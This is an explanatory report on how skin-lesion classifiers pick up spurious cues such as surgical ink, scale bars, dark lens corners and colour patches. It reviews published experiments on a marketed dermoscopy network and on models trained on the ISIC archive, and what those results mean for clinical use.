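# Spurious cues in skin-lesion classifiers: hair, rulers and ink in saliency maps, and what they mean for clinical use of dermoscopy AI

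## How do skin-lesion classifiers work, and what is a spurious cue?

A skin-lesion classifier is a computer model that takes a photograph of a mole or other mark on the skin and returns a score for each diagnosis it covers, such as melanoma or benign mole. Most are neural networks, which learn their rules from thousands of photographs with a known diagnosis. These photographs come from clinics and also show things other than the lesion, such as a surgeon's ink, a ruler, a coloured sticker, hairs or the black rim of a round lens. If one of these appears more often with cancers than with harmless moles, a network can learn to treat it as a sign of cancer. A spurious cue is an image feature that is associated with a diagnosis in the training data but has no medical bearing on it.

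Melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment cells, is the skin cancer most likely to kill. According to the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), survival is above 95% when doctors find it early. But early melanomas can look like ordinary moles, or nevi. Diagnosis has to balance the risk of missing an early melanoma against the risk of cutting out too many benign nevi (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*).

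### What doctors look for

Doctors examining a lesion with the naked eye use the mnemonic ABCDE: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a diameter of 6 mm or more, and evolution (recent change). *Advances in melanoma* gives an accuracy of roughly 65% for naked-eye examination using these criteria.

Dermoscopy is the examination or photography of skin through a dermatoscope, a specially lit lens that usually magnifies ten times. Skin reflects much of the light that falls on it, and the glare hides what lies underneath. Polarised light, or a film of liquid between the lens and the skin, removes the glare. Doctors can then see structures below the surface, such as the pigment network (a brown mesh), globules, dots, streaks, blood vessels and white or blue-grey areas.

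Some doctors judge the whole pattern of a lesion, and others add up points for specific features. The seven-point checklist, set out in *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers*, gives two points each for an atypical network, a blue-whitish veil and atypical vessels. It gives one point each for irregular dots or globules, irregular streaks, irregular blotches and signs of regression, and a total above a set threshold means melanoma. Another method is the dermoscopic ABCD rule, in which the D stands for differential structure rather than diameter. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) notes that the rule depends on an accurate outline of the lesion.

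### From labelled photographs to a melanoma score

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A convolutional neural network, the usual kind of classifier in this field, passes small grids of weights, called filters, across this grid. A filter gives a large output wherever a patch of the image matches its pattern. Filters in the first layer typically respond to edges and spots of colour. Each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs as input, so its filters respond to patterns that span more of the image. The last layer turns these outputs into a number between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis. In this report, x denotes an image and f(x) denotes the number the network assigns to melanoma.

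Training sets the weights. Let y be 1 if the known diagnosis is melanoma and 0 if it is anything else. A common measure of error, the loss, is

L = −[ y · log f(x) + (1 − y) · log(1 − f(x)) ]

The loss is close to zero when the score matches the label and grows without limit as the score nears the wrong end of the scale. After each small batch of images, a procedure called stochastic gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

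In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) describe a typical training procedure. They started with an Inception-v4 network already trained on everyday photographs, resized each skin image to 299 by 299 pixels, and made 60 passes through the training images in batches of 32. They also randomly flipped, rotated, cropped and slightly recoloured the images, a standard way to add variety to a small collection.

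The resulting score reflects the mix of diagnoses in the training set. Bissoto and colleagues point out that this mix matches no real population, because melanomas are extremely rare among moles and most models could not handle training data that imbalanced. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that the patient has a 70% chance of melanoma.

Acting on the score requires choosing a threshold. If 16 of the 20 melanomas and 24 of the 80 nevi in a test set score above 0.5, a threshold of 0.5 gives the classifier a sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) of 80% and a specificity (the share of benign lesions it clears) of 70%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion,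 so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking.

Doctors also trade off sensitivity against specificity. Pham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 81.3%, compared with 49.5% and 91.3% for primary care physicians. Such figures depend heavily on which lesions are in the test.

### Where the photographs come from

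Nearly all researchers in the field use the same few image collections. The largest is the ISIC archive. Abhishek and colleagues cite a survey in which 168 of 177 papers on outlining skin lesions used ISIC images. Kurtansky, in *From Principles to Practice*, counts 549,575 public images in the archive. Most come from total-body photography rather than dermoscopy. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) lists 401,059 total-body images, which were added with a single ISIC competition in 2024. Abhishek and colleagues count somewhat more than 120,000 public dermoscopic images. The equipment used to make them varies widely. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) mention scanned slides, video stills and lenses from 10 to 30 mm across, some of them scratched or dirty.

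HAM10000, a set of 10,015 dermoscopic images that is also available through the archive, shows what "gathered from clinical practice" means. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, assembled it from 20 years of records at a university clinic in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. The Queensland images sat in 122 PowerPoint files. The oldest Viennese ones were photographic slides, and a large part came from a system with which the clinic re-photographs the moles of high-risk patients every 6 to 12 months. The four parts differ sharply in what they contain:

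| Part of HAM10000 | Images | Melanoma images | Melanoma share | Diagnosis confirmed by pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, old slides | 439 | 67 | 15% | 100% |
| Vienna, clinic database | 3,363 | 680 | 20% | 77% |
| Vienna, mole follow-up system | 3,954 | 24 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Queensland practice | 2,259 | 342 | 15% | 100% |

The third collection, the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, is a teaching CD-ROM of about a thousand cases. Its images came from university clinics in Naples, Graz and Florence, according to *Automatic Detection of Blue-White Veil and Related Structures in Dermoscopy Images* (2010). *Towards Automated Melanoma Screening* (2016) notes that the Atlas was meant for training people, "and not for machine learning", and the choice of cases seems to reflect that. When Bissoto and colleagues applied the Atlas's own seven-point scores to its lesions, the AUC was 91.7%,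 while dermatologists had managed 67% on a sample of ISIC images. The two figures come from different lesions and readers, so the gap is only suggestive, but Bissoto and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that whoever compiled the Atlas probably picked many of the cases because they show the textbook signs well.

### What else is in the picture

An artifact is anything visible in the image other than the lesion and the skin. By convention the term includes hair, although hair is part of the patient. Each kind of artifact gets into the photograph in a different way, which often explains why it might be associated with a diagnosis.

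Clinicians draw on the skin in ink to outline an area of interest. A doctor who has already decided on a biopsy has good reason to do this, so ink in a photograph can reflect a suspicion formed before it was taken. Rulers and scale bars show size. Colour patches are coloured stickers or calibration charts beside the lesion, and many images of benign lesions in the ISIC archive contain them. Gel is the contact fluid (the Queensland practice used hand-wash gel or ultrasound gel) and can leave air bubbles or a visible edge.

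Dark corners are the black rim that a round lens leaves in a rectangular photograph. The photographer can usually zoom in or crop until the rim disappears, but Pewton and colleagues explain that a large lesion may not then fit in the frame. Melanomas tend to be larger than benign lesions, which alone could make dark corners more common in images of melanoma.

Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, examined the 25,331 images of the 2019 ISIC competition and found dark corners or similar shading in 9,187, ruler marks in 3,445 and ink in 621, or about one image in forty. Curators can screen out some artifacts. Tschandl and colleagues excluded images in which gel bubbles interfered, but deliberately kept hair because patients in a real clinic have it.

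### Why training picks up whatever predicts the label

The loss depends only on the score and the label, not on which image features produced the score. Relying on a ruler therefore lowers the loss as much as relying on a pigment network, provided both bring the score equally close to the label. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) likewise argue in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* that if a classifier exploits spurious correlations, it does so because they helped to lower the loss.

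A network could reach an AUC of 71% on HAM10000 without any information about the lesion if some trace of colour or sharpness revealed which images came from the Viennese follow-up system. Giving those images a low melanoma score and all others a high one would flag 1,089 of the 1,113 melanoma images (98%) and clear 3,930 of the 8,902 others (44%). A real network might not be able to do this, since Tschandl and colleagues brought the images to a common format and corrected the colours of some. But Bissoto, Valle and Avila suspect that there are differences of this kind, in equipment or procedure, that people cannot see and a network can easily exploit.

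If the collection is split at random into training and test images, as is usual, two in five of the test images will again come from the follow-up system, and hardly any of those will show melanoma. The rule will again reach an AUC of about 71%, so the test will not reveal the problem. If the network is then installed in a practice with a single camera, every image will carry the same trace and get the same score, and the AUC will drop to 50%.

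In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it does well on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, the training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A small network classified new pictures with this layout very well but was reduced to guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned location rather than shape. Location, shape and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all distinguished stars from moons in the training pictures, so no test on pictures with the same layout could have shown which one the network used. They also describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that had learned to recognise individual hospitals, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and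 combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, but did badly on scans from new hospitals.

External validation tests a classifier on images from clinics or devices that supplied no training data. It exposes a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the diagnosis differs in the new images. If doctors at the new clinics also ink the lesions they plan to biopsy, a network that relies on ink will still score well.

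### Skin around the lesion can be evidence

Some cues outside the lesion are medically relevant rather than spurious. Ultraviolet light causes actinic keratoses, scaly growths that can progress to cancer, and the skin around them usually shows severe sun damage. That damage is a valid clue for both a doctor and a network. Bissoto and colleagues hesitate to blank out the background of every image because the surrounding skin may hold "cogent, legitimate information".

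The same pixels can be both a medical sign and a spurious cue. In HAM10000, 295 of the 327 images in the class that includes actinic keratosis come from the Queensland practice, whose patients typically have severe chronic sun damage. Sun-damaged skin in that collection therefore also indicates the clinic, and a network trained on it has no way to separate the medical sign from the clinic marker.

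### Correlated, highlighted, relied on

People who say that a classifier "uses" rulers or ink may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

People who call a cue spurious may mean that it is correlated with the diagnosis in a dataset. Researchers can check this by counting images, without using a model. For example, in a selection of ISIC images with equal numbers of melanomas and non-melanomas, Pewton and colleagues found dark corners in 2,062 of the melanoma images and (by subtraction) 569 of the others. But when Bissoto, Valle and Avila annotated 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Atlas by hand for seven artifacts, none had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. Such a correlation is a property of a particular set of images, and it doesn't show that any model uses the cue.

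Or they may mean that a saliency map highlights the cue. A saliency map is a heat map that scores each region of an image by its estimated influence on one prediction. It concerns a particular model, but it is an estimate, and a bright spot over a ruler does not show how much the prediction would change if the ruler were removed.

The last possibility is that the output changes when someone adds or removes the cue and leaves everything else alone. This is reliance, and for n images it can be written as an average:

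R = (1/n) · Σ [ f(xᵢ with cue) − f(xᵢ without cue) ]

A positive R means that the cue raises melanoma scores. Measuring R requires pairs of images that differ only in the cue. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes how researchers in Heidelberg made such pairs for ink. They either marked the patient's skin and took a second photograph, or added the marking to the first photograph digitally.

A classifier does not necessarily rely on a cue that correlates with the diagnosis. Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained separate networks to detect each of their seven artifacts, and these did well even with 90% of the image covered. This shows that a network can easily find the cues, but a melanoma classifier might still not use them. A small R does not prove that a cue is harmless, because increases on some images can cancel decreases on others. The effect on a patient also depends on the threshold. If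 the threshold is 0.5, ink that adds 0.2 to the score does not change the result for a lesion at 0.1, but it turns one at 0.4 into a suspected melanoma.

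## What do ink, scale bars and dark corners do to a marketed device?

Between 2019 and 2021, dermatologists at the University of Heidelberg published experiments on how surgical ink, scale bars and dark corners affect Moleanalyzer pro, a product that clinics can buy. The software, made by the German company FotoFinder, scores dermoscopic images for malignancy. In each experiment, the group compared the network's results for the same lesions with and without the artifact.

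### Ink on the skin

Surgeons often mark skin with gentian violet, a blue-violet dye. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) made images of 130 lesions (107 benign nevi and 23 melanomas) with and without gentian violet marks, then made a third set by manually cropping out the ink. The network, trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, scored all 390 images.

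Without ink, the network flagged 22 of the 23 melanomas (95.7% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign nevi (84.1% specificity). With ink, it flagged all 23 melanomas but also 58 nevi, and specificity fell to 45.8%. After cropping, it still flagged every melanoma and only 3 nevi (97.2% specificity).

The Heidelberg experiment is strong evidence that the ink caused the false alarms, because it compared pictures of the same nevus with and without ink. The patient, the lesion and the diagnosis were the same in both pictures, so none of them can explain a higher score. Higher scores for inked moles in ordinary clinic records would prove little about the ink, because doctors tend to ink the moles that worry them.

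The totals also show that at least 41 nevi went from cleared to flagged, because false alarms rose by 41. At most 17 could have gone the other way, since the network had flagged only 17 to begin with. In that extreme case, 58 nevi would have become flagged and 17 would have been cleared. If ink made no difference, the two numbers should be roughly equal, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in 100,000 tries.

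Two photographs of the same mole always differ slightly, even without ink. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues measured how much this affects a later version of the same product. They took 2,744 pictures of 385 lesions, varying the zoom, turning the camera in steps of 90 degrees or repeating the shot. The network's classification changed in 7.5% of cases. At that rate, re-photographing 107 nevi would change about 8 classifications, some in each direction, whereas the ink produced a net change of 41 in one direction. The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but the gap is too wide for camera variation to explain. *Skin Deep Unlearning* also describes some of the Heidelberg markings as digital, which leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged.

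Ink harmed the ranking of lesions much less than it harmed specificity. The AUC fell from 96.9% to 92.2%. The 23 melanomas and 107 nevi form 2,461 melanoma-nevus pairs, and the network ranked the nevus higher in about 76 of them without ink and about 192 with it. So most of the false alarms came from ink raising the scores of nevi above the threshold, even where they still scored below the melanomas.

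But an AUC from a set in which every lesion has ink may overstate the network's performance. Suppose ink raises a nevus's score from 0.3 to 0.7. The nevus now outranks an uninked melanoma at 0.6, but it might not if the melanoma had ink too. In a clinic, where only some lesions have ink, the ranking could be worse than in the experiment. It could also look better than it should if doctors mostly ink the lesions that turn out to be melanomas.

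Cropping probably did more than remove the ink, because the network produced only 3 false alarms on the cropped pictures, compared with around 17 on the unmarked ones. Cropping also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change could have helped. A fourth set, with the unmarked pictures cropped in the same way, would have shown how much of the improvement was unrelated to ink. Comparing the marked and unmarked pictures is therefore the cleaner test of ink's effect.

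Winkler and colleagues (2019) also made saliency maps with a simple gradient method, which calculates how strongly the melanoma score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The maps linked the blue markings to the false alarms. This makes it less likely that something else that changed between the two photographs, such as the lighting, caused the false alarms, though the evidence that the classifier relies on the markings would stand without the maps.

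It is less certain why the network responds to ink in this way. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings may have been especially common in the melanoma images used for training. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the network's behaviour, not from a count of the training images. Alternatively, the network may respond to ink because blue-violet dye resembles the blue-grey areas that are a real sign of melanoma, which could happen even if no training image contained ink. Counting inked images by diagnosis in the training set would help decide between the two explanations.

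### Scale bars and dark corners

Scale bars produced the worst single result. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added six scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. These are apparently the same lesions as in the ink experiment, since the numbers and trial registration match. The network had by then been trained on more than 150,000 images.

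Without a scale bar, the network flagged 20 melanomas and wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 nevi. Two of the six bars did not significantly change specificity. The other four reduced it from 87.9% to between 43.9% and zero, so the network wrongly flagged between 60 and all 107 nevi. Sensitivity was at most 95.7% with any bar, so the network missed at least one melanoma even when it flagged every nevus. Two bars also significantly reduced the AUC, one to 84.8% and the other to 52.0%, which is barely better than guessing.

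Only four of the six scale bars did much harm. A network that had learned to associate any ruler with melanoma should have responded to all six. The results fit better with a response to particular designs, perhaps because one maker's bar appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training images, though the experiment did not test this. A clinic therefore cannot assume that its own bar is safe because another one was. The abstract does not name the makers of the four harmful bars, and its advice is to keep all scale bars out of images meant for the network unless there is some specific countermeasure.

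Dark corners did much less damage, and only when they were large. In *Dark corner artefact and diagnostic performance of a market-approved neural network*, Sies, Winkler and colleagues (2021) took images of 60 malignant and 173 benign lesions without dark corners and made three copies of each, adding a small, medium or large black rim. They counted any score above 0.5 as malignant. Small and medium rims left performance about the same. Large rims increased false alarms from 6 to 21, reducing specificity from 96.5% to 87.9%. With large rims, the network also flagged 58 of the 60 cancers instead of 54, a difference that could be due to chance.

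The 15 additional false alarms amount to 9% of the benign lesions, close to the share of verdicts that changed when Zimmermann and colleagues took another picture. But re-photographing moves scores both up and down, whereas the large rims mostly raised them. The blackness itself may not have caused the increase. A large rim also hides more of the surrounding skin than a small one, and the network may have responded to that loss.

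The table sets the experiments side by side. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Pictures | Cancers flagged | Benign lesions wrongly flagged | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| Ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 45.8% | 92.2% |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| No scale bar | 20 of 23 | 13 of 107 | 87.9% | 95.3% |
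| Four harmful scale bars | 20 to 22 of 23 | 60 to 107 of 107 | 0% to 43.9% | Significantly lower with two bars (52.0% and 84.8%) |
| No dark corners | 54 of 60 | 6 of 173 | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Large dark corners | 58 of 60 | 21 of 173 | 87.9% | 96.2% |

Large dark corners did not lower the AUC. They raised the scores, but the network still ranked cancers above benign lesions as well as before, so the effect was much the same as lowering the threshold. A researcher who looked only at the AUC would have concluded that dark corners were harmless. If every picture in a clinic had large dark corners, the clinic could in principle correct for them by raising the threshold. That would not work for a mixture of pictures with and without dark corners, because the higher threshold would miss some cancers in the pictures without them. No threshold can correct a network whose AUC is 52%, because it ranks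 cancers above benign lesions barely more often than chance.

### How much this says about clinics today

The experiments are much better evidence about false alarms than about missed melanomas. The ink experiment included only 23 melanomas, and flagging all 23 is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 85.7%, or one miss in seven. If the scale-bar experiment used the same lesions, it adds no new melanomas. The artifacts that did harm also mainly raised scores. An artifact usually found beside benign lesions, such as a colour patch, could instead pull a real melanoma below the threshold, but the group's three experiments did not test this.

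Digitally pasting a scale bar into a photograph changes only the pixels the bar covers, so camera variation cannot explain the change in score. But a pasted bar may be sharper than one seen through a lens, or sit in a different place, and the network might respond to those differences. Photographs of skin with real ink on it do not have this problem, which is one reason to give the ink result more weight than the scale-bar result, even though the worst bar harmed performance more.

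How much an artifact matters in practice also depends on how often it appears, and the experiments put it in every picture. Wegley and colleagues found ink in about one in forty of the 2019 ISIC images. If a clinic had ink in the same share of its nevus pictures, and ink lowered specificity by 38 percentage points in those pictures, overall specificity would fall by only about one point. Ruler marks were in about one in seven of the ISIC images. If they were as common in the clinic's nevus pictures, and all were as harmful as the worst bar in the Heidelberg test, the loss would be about 12 points. Clinics differ in how they take pictures, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show why a rare artifact with a large effect can go unnoticed in a clinic's overall statistics.

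The product has also changed since. Even between the ink and scale-bar experiments, its results on pictures without artifacts shifted from 22 melanomas detected and 17 false alarms to 20 and 13. NICE, which advises the health service in England, lists version 3.4 of Moleanalyzer pro in *Regulatory information* as a class I medical device, the lowest risk class in Europe. According to FotoFinder's *Safety and Quality at the Highest Level Thanks to MDR Certification*, the company switched to the newer European device rules in 2023, and its AI-supported dermoscopy software is certified in class IIa, one step higher. A user manual that FotoFinder (2024) issued that June covers software from version 6.1 onwards. A new version or a higher class does not by itself mean that ink no longer affects the score.

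Zimmermann and colleagues tested the class IIa product, and their results are fairly reassuring about ordinary variation in photography. On the first picture of each lesion, the network had a sensitivity of 91.9% and a specificity of 87.8%. About 87% of the variation in scores came from differences between lesions, and the rest from differences between pictures of the same lesion. They still advise doctors to use the software to support a decision, not as a diagnostic tool on its own. They varied zoom, rotation and repetition, so their results cannot show whether the newer version still responds to ink, scale bars or large dark corners.

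FotoFinder's current marketing page for *Moleanalyzer pro* advertises a heat map, available only in the online version, that is supposed to help doctors understand the score and see whether artifacts may have influenced it. This wording leaves open the possibility that artifacts can still affect the result. A heat map does not change the score, so the doctor must notice the problem and decide what to do about it.

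All three artifact experiments come from one department and concern one product, so they do not establish how other marketed classifiers behave. Researchers elsewhere also study marketed networks. For example, Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions under suspicion of melanoma*, evaluated one in primary care clinics across Australia. But a field test measures accuracy on whatever pictures the clinics take, and it can isolate the effect of ink only if someone also photographs the same lesions without it. This is easy to do for harmless moles. A clinic could photograph a hundred of them before and after inking them with a surgical marker, run both sets through the current version of the classifier, and count how many classifications change.

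## How far do models trained on public images rely on what surrounds the lesion?

The Heidelberg experiments tested a finished product. Researchers who train their own classifiers on public images can also control what a network learns from, for instance by hiding the lesion in every training image. If the network can still tell melanomas from benign lesions, something other than the lesion's colours and structures must carry information about the diagnosis.

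### Hiding the lesion

Bissoto and colleagues ran this experiment in 2019 on 2,594 ISIC images of melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses (common harmless growths). They compared the full images with three versions that hid progressively more:

- a blacked-out lesion, which has lost its colours and structures but still shows its outline, and so whether the border is irregular
- a black box just large enough to cover the lesion, which hides the border but still reveals the lesion's size
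- a black box of at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, or 70% of the area, which also hides the size unless the lesion needs an even larger box.

They trained a separate network on each version with 70% of the images, then tested it on the other 30% with the same parts hidden. Over ten random splits, the AUC averaged 86.3% for full images, 77.3% for blacked-out lesions, 77.1% for the fitted box and 71.1% for the large box. As a check, they trained and tested a network on completely black images, and its AUC was 50%, the level expected by chance.

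The result to explain is why the network scored 71.1% when guessing would give 50%. Bissoto and colleagues point out that 71.1% is also higher than the 67% that 157 German dermatologists achieved on ISIC images, but this comparison is less damning than it sounds. The dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, and the network had trained on photographs from the same collection as its test images, so it could have learned quirks of that collection that would mean nothing to a doctor.

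The experiment also measures how much information is available around the lesion, not how much an ordinary classifier relies on it. A network given images without the lesion has to use whatever is left, but one given the full image may make little use of the same cues because the lesion provides better ones.

In their 2020 follow-up, Bissoto, Valle and Avila found signs of such a difference. They picked six images with conspicuous artifacts and checked which other images each network represented most similarly. For the network trained on full images, the closest matches to a picture with dark corners or ink shared oval shapes rather than just the artifact. These shapes could come from a lens rim, a gel bubble, an ink mark or the border of a large lesion. A network trained with boxes over the lesions matched pictures much more by their artifacts, such as dark corners, hair or patches of a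 similar colour, and by the size and position of the lesion. Six hand-picked examples are limited evidence, but they suggest that hiding the lesion makes a network rely more on artifacts.

Bissoto and colleagues (2019) also tried giving networks medical information directly, as maps of the lesion's outline and the location of five dermoscopic structures, including the pigment network and globules. A network trained on the maps alone did worse than the networks given only the surrounding skin, and adding the maps to the full images did not help. This could mean that networks learn little from the dataset about the signs doctors use. But the maps show only where a structure is, not whether it looks typical or irregular, which is much of what a doctor judges.

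### Putting the same background behind every lesion

Bissoto, Valle and Avila then replaced the background in every training and test image with a blur made by averaging all the training images pixel by pixel. They repeated all four versions of the experiment with this background, and also tested networks trained on ISIC images on 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy. The table gives AUCs only for networks trained on ISIC images.

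| Visible part of the lesion | ISIC, real background | ISIC, average background | Atlas, real background | Atlas, average background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 86.3% | 81.5% | 83.5% | 77.1% |
| Outline only | 77.3% | 72.7% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| None (fitted box) | 77.1% | 67.0% | 71.3% | 67.2% |
| None (large box) | 71.1% | 59.8% | 71.5% | 64.1% |

With the large box on the average background, the images differ only in the box's position and, for the largest lesions, its size. The network still reached an AUC of 59.8% on ISIC. Position and size therefore account for about 10 of the 21 percentage points above chance, and the real pixels around the box for the other 11. This split is only a rough guide, because AUC points do not strictly add up.

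Lesion size is a real sign of melanoma, but how large a lesion looks in a photograph also depends on the magnification, and Bissoto, Valle and Avila note that no guideline keeps sizes comparable across images. The lesion's position in the frame probably depends more on the photographer than on the disease.

The 77.3% result for blacked-out lesions on real backgrounds seems less strange given that a bare silhouette on the average background gave 72.7%. Most of the 77.3% could come from the lesion's outline, which doctors also use.

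When the large box hid the lesion, the networks did as well on the Atlas (71.5%) as on ISIC, although they had not trained on any Atlas images. Position and size contributed more on the Atlas than on ISIC, about 14 points above chance, and the surrounding pixels contributed about 7 points. Some of the information in those pixels therefore seems specific to ISIC, while some carries over to another collection. Colour patches and gel edges cannot explain the part that carries over, because the Atlas has neither, but dark corners or the skin could.

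A strip of skin at the edge of an image can give hints about the patient's age and the lesion's location on the body. Bissoto and colleagues (2019) mention that dermatologists consider both, but thought it unlikely that the edges held real medical information. Their reason was that none of the diagnostic checklists could be scored from the edges, but those checklists cover only the lesion and leave out age and location.

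Researchers still disagree about whether the skin around a lesion helps with diagnosis. *CAMEO* (2026), which proposes editing this skin in training images, states that healthy surrounding skin carries no diagnostic information. It warns that a network can treat skin tone as evidence for a diagnosis if most photographs of that diagnosis show lighter skin. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) argues that redness and pigmentation around the lesion can support a diagnosis, and cites a study in which isolating the lesion did not always improve classification. The warning about skin tone is reasonable, but *CAMEO*'s broader claim about surrounding skin is hard to reconcile with the sun damage around actinic keratoses.

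The network in the top row of the table is the closest to an ordinary classifier, because it can see the whole lesion. Replacing the background reduced its AUC by 4.8 points on ISIC and 6.4 points on the Atlas. If the background had contributed only quirks of the ISIC collection, replacing it should have had little effect on the Atlas. The larger drop there suggests that the background holds some information that is useful beyond ISIC, whether medical or spurious. This evidence is weak, though, because the Atlas has no hand-drawn lesion outlines. Bissoto, Valle and Avila used outlines produced by another network, and any mistakes in them would have cut away parts of the lesion.

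### Looking for the cues by hand

To find out what in the background was informative, Bissoto, Valle and Avila examined the seven artifacts they had labelled by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. These artifacts correlated at most modestly with malignancy. Buler, Buler and colleagues (2026), in *A Holistic Approach to Multi-Modal Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, have since published 57,630 artifact labels for another ISIC dataset and report that artifacts are significantly more common with some diagnoses than others. Both findings can be true, because even a small difference can be statistically significant in a dataset of thousands of images.

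The networks trained to detect these artifacts had AUCs from 85.3% (gel bubbles) to 98.2% (rulers and patches) on full ISIC images, and from 71.3% to 97.9% with 90% of each image covered. On the Atlas, the ruler detector's AUC fell from 98.2% to 70.3% and the ink detector's from 97.8% to 75.7%. With 90% of each Atlas image covered, the ink detector did no better than chance (50.1%). The networks had apparently learned what rulers and ink look like in ISIC photographs, which did not transfer well to the Atlas. The Heidelberg scale-bar results fit the same pattern, since only four of the six designs did much harm.

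Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tested when a network that detects an artifact also uses it for the diagnosis. They digitally added a microscope lens to melanoma images from the 2019 ISIC dataset and trained ten networks, with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma training images. They then measured how much of the variation in each layer's output the lens could explain. In the network trained without the lens, the early layers detected it, but its effect had almost disappeared by the later layers, which produce the score. In a network trained with the lens in 40% of the melanoma images, its effect remained prominent through to the score.

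The more often the lens had appeared with melanoma in training, the more the network's accuracy depended on it. Rane and colleagues tracked nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, and the lens's share of their combined influence on the final output rose from about zero to 43%. This makes it unlikely that any one of the seven natural artifacts explains the signal in the background, because their correlations are modest.

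Bissoto, Valle and Avila offer two explanations for where the signal comes from. One is that a network combines many weak cues into a strong one. This is mathematically plausible. Suppose that each cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in melanomas and benign lesions, and that the cues are independent. A cue with an AUC of A then separates the two groups by

d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(A)

standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Seven equally good cues together separate them by √7 · d. To reach a combined AUC of 71.1%, each cue would need an AUC of only about 58%. Real artifacts are either present or absent, and they often occur together, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that seven cues can look unimpressive one at a time and still add up to a serious problem.

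Bissoto, Valle and Avila consider the other explanation, invisible differences in equipment or procedure, more probable. Both explanations could be true. The results on the Atlas count somewhat against hidden camera differences as the only explanation, since traces specific to the ISIC clinics should not help with pictures from elsewhere. One way to test the weak-cue explanation would be to train a simple model on only the seven labels. If its AUC came close to that of the networks that saw only the background, there would be little left for invisible differences to explain.

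### Colour patches beside benign lesions

Colour patches have a much stronger link to the diagnosis in the ISIC archive. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) downloaded 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images and found patches in 8,973 of the benign images (46%) and none of the malignant ones. A rule that called every image with a patch benign and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of about 73%. The hand-labelled subset of 2,594 images showed no comparable link, so the strength of a spurious cue can depend heavily on which images a researcher takes from the archive.

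Nauta and colleagues used 80% of their images to fine-tune only the final layers of a pretrained VGG16, a standard network. They then changed the test images in two ways and ran them through the network again.

In benign images that contained a patch, the researchers replaced the patch with artificial skin using inpainting, in which a second network fills a chosen area with pixels that match the surroundings. In malignant images, they pasted patches cut from benign photographs beside the lesion. They discarded any image in which the pasted patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

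Their main measure is the mean absolute deviation, the average size of the change in the malignancy score:

MAD = (1/n) · Σ | f(xᵢ altered) − f(xᵢ original) |

Here f(x) is the score for any skin cancer, not just melanoma. Unlike the average R defined earlier, this measure does not include the direction of each change, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out. Nauta and colleagues therefore also report how often the score moved towards the wrong answer and how often it crossed their threshold of 0.4.

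Removing the patch from benign images changed the score by 0.27 on average. The score rose in 99.7% of these images, and the classification changed from benign to malignant in 21.1%, which reduced specificity from 99.9% to 78.8%.

Adding a patch to malignant images harmed the network's performance far more. The score changed by 0.46 on average and fell in 98.9% of cases. The network had flagged about 320 of the 361 cancers without a patch but flagged only 69 with one, so sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Nauta and colleagues say that 69.5% of the cancers initially recognised were reclassified as benign, but the fall in sensitivity shows that this is a percentage of all 361. With a patch added, the network missed about 78% of the cancers it had initially recognised.

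The patch lowered the scores of cancers, whereas the artifacts in the Heidelberg experiments mainly caused false alarms. An ordinary test on ISIC images would not reveal the patch's effect on cancer scores, because no malignant image in the collection has a patch. The patches would even make the classifier look better, since its specificity was 75.0% on the full test set but 53.7% on images without patches.

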